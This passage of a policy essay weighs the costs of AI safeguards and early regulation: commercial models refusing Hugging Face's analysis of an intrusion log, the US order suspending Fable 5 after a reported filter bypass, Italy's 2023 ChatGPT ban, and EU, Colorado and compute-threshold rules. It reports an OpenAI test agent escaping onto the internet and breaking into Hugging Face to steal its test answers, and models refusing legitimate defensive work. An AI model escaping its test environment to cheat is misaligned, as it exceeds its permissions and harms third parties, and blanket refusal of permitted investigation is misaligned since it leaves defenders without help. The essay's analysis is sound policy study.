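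All three models date from 2024, before Anthropic first put safety classifiers on a flagship model, so the study is weak evidence about how often current systems refuse defenders. It is better evidence that telling a model the work is authorized doesn't solve the problem.

### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, ran into this problem during a real attack. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to its test. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

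The security team had to work out what the agent had reached, which passwords and keys it had taken, and which of its traces were decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial AI models. The log was full of real attack commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

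The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical report as saying that they "refused a large part of that work". Fable 5's usual fallback would not have solved this, because it hands blocked requests to an Opus model.

The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face reports that the AI analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

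The blocked work was valuable. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agent had scrambled much of the data it sent out, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team found after reproducing the agent's key. A company that stopped at the plain search might have left stolen passwords working. Hugging Face reduced that risk because it also began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution.

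David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, concluded that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, also quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who said that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, and he had previously opposed restricting them. The company was more restrained in its written disclosure, where it said that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" (those that run on a developer's own servers) and that it was sharing its experience with the providers. That concession is more persuasive because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

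The same filters can also block ordinary security checks. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker.

### How much time the refusals cost

Hugging Face has not published how much time it lost to refusals, but the dates set a rough limit. The agent's last action came on the afternoon of Monday, July 13, and the company's disclosure on Thursday, July 16 already described the results from GLM 5.2. The failed attempts, the switch and the first analysis therefore all happened within a few days, and the refusals probably took up only a small part of that time.

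It is also unclear whether the lost time helped the intruder, and nothing published so far shows that the refusals increased the damage. If the team analysed most of the log after shutting the agent out, the refusals delayed the search for stolen credentials but did not keep the agent inside for longer. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and that Hugging Face had already done so. The only customer content the agent is known to have opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test.

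But Hugging Face was unusually well placed to cope. It had engineers who worked with open models every day and computers powerful enough to run a large one. Z.ai had also released GLM 5.2 only a month earlier. A hospital or town council in the same position might have had to examine 17,000 events by hand.

### Verified access for defenders

Developers' main answer is trusted access. Anthropic's version, the Cyber Verification Program, existed before the intrusion. According to the security firm Cycode, Anthropic sorts the security work it blocks into two groups. Users it has verified can do high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a flaw to test it. Prohibited work, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, stays blocked for everyone.

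Unverified users can still review code, repair known flaws, sort through security alerts and look for flaws in their own programs, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. The filters may interrupt them when they analyse malware or check whether an attack works. By autumn 2026 the programme had three levels of access. Large businesses and customers who connect their own software to Claude could apply for any level, but ordinary subscribers could apply only for Defense Access.

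OpenAI has run a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, since February 2026. It verifies individuals automatically and takes requests from companies, according to *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to the scheme after the attack, and acknowledged that Hugging Face was already using open models to investigate when the two companies first spoke (OpenAI, 2026).

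Applying in the middle of an attack would probably have been too slow. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page gave a target of two business days for a decision. It let only an organisation's administrators apply, and it excluded customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. If Hugging Face had applied on July 13, it could have waited until July 15 for a decision. The agent had taken less than 13 hours to get from its first foothold to full control of several groups of servers. Anthropic could sometimes decide fast enough, but a company under attack can't count on that. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom the filters blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later.

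Hugging Face would have done better to enrol in advance, though that might not have been enough. At the time, the programme covered several Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5. Verification was meant to unlock malware analysis, which is close to what the team needed. But the logs also recorded an intruder stealing credentials and data, and a classifier could mistake a request to explain those steps for a request to carry them out. In a September letter to a verified customer, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting such false positives to its staff for review. These reports help improve the filter, but they are little use to someone who needs an answer within the hour.

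Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, argues in a SANS post that a process for granting exceptions can't replace a model the team has already tested. Hugging Face also advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run in-house. DeGrazia's *When Frontier Models Say No* recommends keeping both commercial and local models, since commercial models are usually better and many tasks can move between the two. A local model also keeps stolen passwords on the organization's own systems, which verified access can't do.

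Smaller organisations may get more from security products with a strong model built in. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the restricted model was available in the company's security product and would soon be in its partners' tools.

### A cost or an added risk

If a filter makes a security team spend an extra afternoon on a routine review, the team has lost time, just as a biologist delayed by a filter would. If the delay gives an intruder more time or leaves stolen passwords working, the filter has added to the harm it was meant to prevent. That harm should be subtracted from the filter's benefit rather than counted as lost time.

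Suppose attacks on computers would cause $10 billion of damage a year without a filter. The filter hinders some attackers and prevents 5% of the damage, which leaves $9.5 billion. But it also slows defenders down, so the remaining attacks do 2% more damage. That brings the total to $9.69 billion, so the filter saves $310 million instead of $500 million. If the filter made the remaining attacks 6% more damaging, the total would be $10.07 billion, and people would be better off without it.

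A filter that prevents a share *a* of the damage and makes the rest worse by a share *d* does more harm than good once *d* exceeds *a* / (1 − *a*). This threshold doesn't depend on the total damage, so how terrible cyberattacks could become does not by itself justify a strict filter.

Nobody has measured *a* or *d*. Attackers use hosted models even though open ones exist, so *a* is probably above zero. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of it involved Fable- or Mythos-class models. Those models' filters and restrictions may be the reason, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three months by the end of August, and the report covers only notable cases that Anthropic detected.

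The Hugging Face attack is also evidence for safeguards, because OpenAI had switched them off on the models that carried it out. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the protections on its public products would have detected the intrusion. But detecting an attack doesn't require refusing to help an investigator, so this is stronger evidence for monitoring than for the blocks that Hugging Face ran into.

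Those blocks were too broad. By Linder and colleagues' measures, decoding the record of an attack that has already happened would help a defender a great deal and usually do very little to advance a new attack. An attacker could abuse an exception for this work by presenting unfinished attack code as evidence and asking why it fails. A filter could still allow a model to explain what the code did and which passwords it took, but block it from repairing the code.

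## Emergency shutdowns ordered by governments

Anthropic made Fable 5's security filters so broad that they frustrated defenders. Yet three days after the model went on sale in June 2026, the US government concluded that people could get past the filters, and its order led Anthropic to switch the model off for all customers worldwide. In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority had similarly cut off the country's access to ChatGPT. A shutdown takes away a tool people already use, usually without notice, and officials have to decide on it before they know much about the danger.

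### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a data breach at OpenAI exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, the Italian news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) describes the order as a temporary limit on data processing, so it was not formally a ban on the product. But ChatGPT can't answer a question without processing it, and OpenAI closed the service to Italian users.

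The Garante relied on the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The Italian supervisory authority temporarily suspended ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data and had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models.

Some Italian lawyers criticized the procedure. In a mailing-list post that Benedetto (2023) quotes, Carlo Blengino objected that the Garante's president had signed the order alone, citing extraordinary urgency without explaining it. The full board ratified the order nine days later.

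OpenAI offered to meet on April 3, the first working day after the news broke. On April 11, the authority published nine demands in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante privacy, 2023) and promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by April 30. The company had to explain on its website how it used personal data for training, and let both users and non-users of ChatGPT object to that use. It had to correct false statements about people, or erase their data if correction was technically impossible. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and ask Italian users their age. The last two demands, a plan for verifying ages and a publicity campaign in the Italian media, could be met later. ChatGPT returned on April 28.

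None of the nine demands concerned the security of users' data, although the breach was the most recent harm to them. The shutdown also did nothing for Italians whose data OpenAI had already used for training. It did stop the company from collecting more data from Italian users and kept children off the service. But the Garante could have issued the same list with the same deadline in March and left ChatGPT running. The best defence of the ban is that it made OpenAI respond within days, though nobody knows whether a deadline backed by the threat of a ban would have worked as quickly.

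### What happened to Italian programmers

The ban gave economists an unusual chance to measure what people lose when a government removes an AI tool overnight. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian programmers' activity after the ban with the change in Austria and France over the same days. If nothing else affected the countries differently during that time, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the ban.

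They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. That figure covers only releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to install, and only programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On an average day 2.4% of this group released something, and the ban lowered that by about 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of activity, such as the amount of code people submitted, showed no statistically significant change, and programmers without an affiliation showed no effect.

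The 50% figure also rests on small numbers. The published figures imply about 960 Italians in the affected group, so the fall amounts to roughly 23 fewer occasions over two days on which a developer released something. The margin of error ranges from a fall of about 10% to about 90%.

Many Italians looked for a way around the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale on the first working day and averaged 21 points above the expected level over the week. Use of the harder-to-block entrances to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers lost time setting up these workarounds, but could not observe anyone doing so.

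A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, and reached a different conclusion. They used data on more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on each side of the ban. Overall, they found no significant effect on the quantity or quality of the code people produced, but the daily chance of a programmer closing an "issue" (a reported fault or other task) fell by about a third.

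The overall result hid a difference between newcomers and veterans. Among people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of producing any work on a given day rose by 8 or 9%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Longer-standing users produced about as much as before, and there is weak evidence that they closed fewer issues. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the ChatGPT of early 2023 may have given beginners faulty code that took a long time to correct, but acknowledge that it may simply have distracted the beginners.

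The second study is the better guide. It doesn't support the idea that the ban halved anyone's output, but it doesn't show that the ban was harmless either. It covers only four working days, and programmers lost just one tool among several, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy. Nobody measured the effect on students, translators or small businesses in a comparable way. The gain for beginners also depended on a chatbot that made many more mistakes than today's models, so a similar ban now could have the opposite effect.

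### The order against Fable 5

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials on the night of Thursday, June 11, that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filters, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The model had been released two days earlier. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

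In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a government licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

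The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality as requests came in. The company could comply only by cutting off access for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The legal basis was shaky. American export rules allow the Commerce Department to notify a single company by private letter that it needs a licence to export something. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. The department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government might reply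 that a foreign rival can train its own model on many of Fable 5's answers. Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

### Whether the bypass was dangerous

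The two sides disagree about what happened that Friday. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, who was advising President Trump, said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that officials had given no details and that the company had never refused to fix anything. On either account, less than a day passed between Amazon's warning and the order.

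Anthropic's main defence is that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find some software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response "seems way out of line".

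These tests show that the researchers obtained nothing harmful. They are weaker evidence about what a more determined person could have obtained with the same workaround, and Fox Business reported that it had opened up the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic denies this. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, examined the filters used before and after the incident and agreed that both were extremely strong. If Anthropic has reported the centre's view accurately, that is good evidence for the company, because the centre belongs to the department that issued the order.

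The government may have had a second reason. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would not address that concern, since Mythos 5 has fewer filters to get past. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk and not on a phone call. He would not confirm or deny Amazon's role, according to S&P Global (2026).

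On June 14 more than 100 security executives and researchers published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group. The signatories argued that the bypass only let people check code for flaws, which is defensive work, and that attackers could do the same with other models. They called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. That claim is harder to accept than their argument about the bypass, because two weeks later Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at this work than any other model.

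AI Village, which runs public contests to break AI safeguards and helped draft the letter, raises a broader objection in *On Fable and Export Controls*. It notes that determined attackers can get past the safeguards on any language model. If one bypass is enough to justify a shutdown, no leading model could stay on sale.

The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless finds the government's case persuasive, arguing in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that an official who fears that foreigners are obtaining a dangerous capability should stop the export first and judge the technical merits afterwards. This is sensible if the judgement follows quickly, since a shutdown of a day or two does little harm and may prevent a great deal. But the most useful check, whether weaker models could do the same, took hours. Anthropic had run a first version of it by the evening of the order, and the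 government could have repeated it over the weekend. An unexamined warning was therefore not enough to justify continuing the shutdown into a second and third week.

### A stricter filter in return

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable.

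The model came back with a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admitted that the classifier, which adds to the model's existing safety margin, also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users were complaining about tighter limits on coding within days.

It is unclear how much the new filter improved safety. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. An attacker who wants only what Amazon's researchers obtained can therefore still get it, while programmers doing ordinary work get a weaker model more often. The filter is worthwhile only if the technique could have led to something Opus 4.8 can't do, and Anthropic says it found no sign of that.

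Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models, tell officials about serious bypasses, and set aside computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for rating bypasses by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easy they are to discover. Officials had no such scale when Lutnick acted on June 12. President Trump had signed an order on June 2 giving departments 60 days to decide which models were powerful enough to need special treatment, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* notes that this work was almost certainly unfinished ten days later.

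### Losses that nobody measured

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what the June shutdown cost Anthropic's customers. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 to strike down the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion employs developers in Canada and was building Fable 5 into its products, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company claimed that every day of the ban disrupted its business, but Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* gives no figure for the cost.

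Anthropic's own accounts don't settle what the shutdown cost. The company listed it as a business risk in its IPO prospectus and warned that similar orders could follow. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports no figure for lost revenue. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that two revenue figures published about ten weeks apart can't isolate the effect of a 19-day interruption. FutureSearch estimated that the ban had lowered its worst-case valuation of Anthropic, and that lifting the ban reversed half to three-quarters of the damage. This is one firm's forecast, and it concerns investors rather than customers.

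The direct losses were probably modest for most people. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short for many businesses to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. But companies had to spend hours, which nobody has totaled, finding every piece of software that might call the banned models and checking which foreign employees could reach them, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised.

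The partners using Mythos 5 to look for flaws had more to lose, and Axios reported that the order had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of American allies. But two or three weeks without the model may have delayed few repairs to open-source software, because maintainers already had far more reports than they could handle. Organisations repairing their own systems probably lost more.

### How the two orders compare

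Italy's order had the firmer legal basis. The GDPR expressly allows an authority to limit data processing, and lawyers mainly questioned the urgency, while in the American case they questioned whether the law applied. The Garante also published its conditions, so OpenAI knew what it had to do to reopen. Anthropic had to work out from conversations with officials what the government objected to. On June 18, members of Congress were still asking the Commerce Department what criteria it would use to lift the order (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

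Both governments could have done less. The Garante could have set a deadline. The Commerce Department could have let approved partners keep Mythos 5 from the start, which is roughly the arrangement it accepted two weeks later. A way past Fable 5's filters is irrelevant to a model that has few filters and goes only to selected users. If the department suspected that one partner had let in a Chinese group, it could have cut off only that partner. For Fable 5, it could have told Anthropic to send all questions about software flaws to a weaker model while the company trained a better filter. This would have disrupted programmers' work for two weeks, but everyone else would have kept the model.

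Each service came back within about a month, sooner than Anthropic corrected its biology filter. One likely reason is that a total shutdown affects every customer at once, including large companies with lawyers and access to ministers. The problems that lasted affected smaller groups. Programmers whose harmless requests set off the new classifier had much less influence than all of Fable 5's users together.

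The ban in Italy led to privacy notices, objection forms and an age check, which are modest changes that a privacy regulator would have wanted anyway. The Garante also continued its investigation, and its website notice *ChatGPT* links to a further decision from November 2024.

The American order had wider effects because it changed what other developers expect. OpenAI gave the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them in July, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the preview as mandatory. The June 2 order had set up a voluntary scheme for such previews, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it. People who want governments to test powerful models before release may welcome that result. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent process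 and clear technical grounds. If officials can shut down a developer by private letter, without published criteria, the developer has a strong reason to please them but little guidance on what would make its model safe enough.

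## Laws written before the technology or the standards were settled

When the US government forced Fable 5 offline, Anthropic had to guess what would satisfy officials. A law can set out the conditions years before they apply, but legislators then have to predict what the technology will look like when the law takes effect.

Lawmakers who write AI laws early may regulate the wrong thing, because the systems that come to matter differ from the ones they had in mind. They may set a numerical threshold that identifies dangerous models well at first but badly a few years later. The law may also take effect before anyone can say how to comply. The European Union's AI Act has had all three problems, and Colorado repealed its own AI law before it applied.

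### A law drafted before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses and placing strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Software that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk regardless of how it worked.

This approach suits a system whose purpose is known in advance. ChatGPT, which arrived 19 months later, can rank job applicants, write a poem or explain a contract, and its developer doesn't know which a customer will ask for. During negotiations, national governments and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act*, the Parliament's guide to the law's timetable. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

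The original proposal therefore had a serious gap, but slow negotiations gave legislators time to fill it. If they had passed the 2021 draft within a year, Europe's new AI law would have had no chapter on the models behind chatbots. Another gap remained in the 2024 Act, which did not expressly ban apps that turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images. Legislators added a ban in 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the spread of such tools since the Act's adoption.

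### High-risk duties without standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Companies would have to use suitable training data, keep records, let people oversee the system, and show that it was accurate and secure before selling it.

A company that sells hiring software needs to know how accurate the software must be and how to measure its accuracy. In European product law, the answers usually come from harmonised standards, technical documents that standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Regulators presume that a company following them complies with the law. In some cases the company can also assess its own product instead of paying an outside body to do it.

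The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that they published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Many national governments also missed an August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the rules.

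In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the duties until it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, with a final start date in case they never were. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Duties for stand-alone systems now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028.

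The European Parliament approved the delay on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). National governments approved it on June 29, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The change entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline. Fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan, but if the remaining standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

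### Estimates of the cost

In its original assessment, the European Commission estimated that the high-risk duties would cost an affected company at most about €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if its systems needed verification. Across the EU, it estimated costs of at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposed delay, calculated that missing standards would raise these costs by 34%. Waiting for the standards would therefore save €68 million to €204 million a year.

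The 34% figure comes from a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. The survey drew 44 replies, and not everyone answered every question. On the cost question, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50 to 80%, and 27% expected 20 to 50%. The rest gave no figure. The exact percentages are consistent with only 15 or 30 companies having answered this question.

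The Commission's average of 34% is also odd. Using 80% for the top group and the midpoints for the other two produces that average only if every company without a figure is counted as expecting no increase. Leaving those companies out gives an average of about 57% and a saving of €113 million to €340 million a year. But companies that wanted a delay had a reason to give high figures.

All these costs are predictions. The Commission acknowledged that it had no reliable figures on compliance costs, because most of the Act did not yet apply. Some companies had already begun preparing, but the survey doesn't show what they spent on the high-risk duties.

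One duty had already cost companies money. Since February 2025, the law had required organisations that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Legislators added the requirement during negotiations, so the Commission's original assessment did not cover it. In the survey, 54% of respondents said uncertainty about the requirement had cost them extra, even though they were already training staff. About 36% put their extra costs at up to €10,000 a year, and another 17% at €10,000 to €50,000.

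Large companies were overrepresented in the survey, so the Commission assumed a much lower average of up to €1,000 for each of about 223,000 companies. That comes to €223 million a year, more than half of the €297 million to €433 million that it expected to save from all its changes to the Act. But Parliament insisted on keeping a weaker version of the duty. Companies must still support their staff's learning, though nobody has to reach a particular level, so they will probably not save the full amount.

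The Commission also wanted to stop registering systems whose makers had decided they were exempt from the high-risk rules. It estimated that this would save €148,500 a year across the EU, or €100 for each of at most 1,485 companies. Campaigners considered the register vital because it lets outsiders see which companies have exempted themselves. Legislators kept registration in a simpler form, which was sensible because removing it would have saved so little.

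### Objections to the delay

In July 2025 more than 40 company heads, including those of ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, according to Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*. Dozens of civil-society groups and several academics opposed any delay. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) argues that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards and should not benefit from them. The letter cites research on companies' influence over the standards process, but influence over a standard's content doesn't prove that companies delayed it.

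Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, the second letter, makes a stronger complaint. Sent as final negotiations approached in 2026, it objects that the Commission never carried out an impact assessment of the changes and that people would go without timely protection from biometric identification and from AI in schools. The Commission did estimate the savings for companies. It admitted that the delay could postpone benefits for people's rights, but it judged that loss proportionate without putting a number on it.

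Some of the loss will continue after the delay ends. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling it without meeting the duties until the company significantly changes the design. Hiring software first sold in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from rules that would have covered it under the original timetable.

Others thought the changes did too little for companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". If the duties themselves are too heavy, companies will face the same burden 16 months later.

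Some delay was reasonable, because companies could not know what regulators would accept and many countries had no regulator ready to tell them. But an employer doesn't need a technical standard to assign a trained person to oversee its hiring software. Legislators could have started duties like this in 2026 and postponed the rest.

### Counting operations

General-purpose models have no single use, so they needed a different test from the one for hiring software. Legislators in Europe and officials in the United States both chose the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can estimate this before training by counting roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

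President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the order's threshold. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

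*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the two thresholds as an initial filter for picking out models to examine more closely. Neither was supposed to measure danger precisely. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and a high threshold exempts small companies and universities that could never afford to train a model above it.

As training methods improve, the same amount of computation produces more capable models every year. Suppose the ability to help make a biological weapon first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, and the computation needed for it falls by two-thirds each year. After a little over four years, a developer could reproduce that ability with 10²⁵ operations and stay below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to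 fail to mitigate risk".

Developers can also get more out of a small model by using more computation when it answers. The model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model answering in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in a model that makes repeated attempts. Every law and order it compares counts computation during training, and none imposes duties based on computation at the time of use. Developers can also adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1% of its original training computation.

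The threshold is becoming too broad as well. As computing gets cheaper, more companies train models above 10²⁵ operations, including many that are no longer near the front of the field. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

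Raising the threshold would exempt more ordinary models, but it would also let more small, capable ones through. Lowering it would do the reverse. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a smaller model as risky. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. It listed a review among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to an update.

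### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's legislature passed its AI Act in May 2024. Like Europe's high-risk rules, it covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it required users to assess each system's effects every year.

The start date moved from February to June 30, 2026, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the act before it took effect. Critics had objected to the original act's broad scope, its burden on Colorado businesses and uncertainty about how to comply, according to Byte Back (2026), a law blog. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It retains requirements to inform people and keep records, with penalties of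 up to $20,000 per violation.

The new law is due to start on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's x.AI could delay it. The new law requires the state to write detailed rules, which the original act only allowed, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. These rules could remove some of the uncertainty critics complained about, if companies get them in time to comply.

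Because the original act never applied, no company paid a fine under it or had to carry out its yearly assessments. Businesses spent money preparing for it, though no public total exists, and the law firm Baker Botts advised them to check whether those preparations would suit the new law. The act can fairly be criticized for asking too much before the state had explained how to comply, but it was not premature, because discrimination in hiring and lending was a known problem before 2024.

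### California's two bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Wiener also wrote.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
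|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
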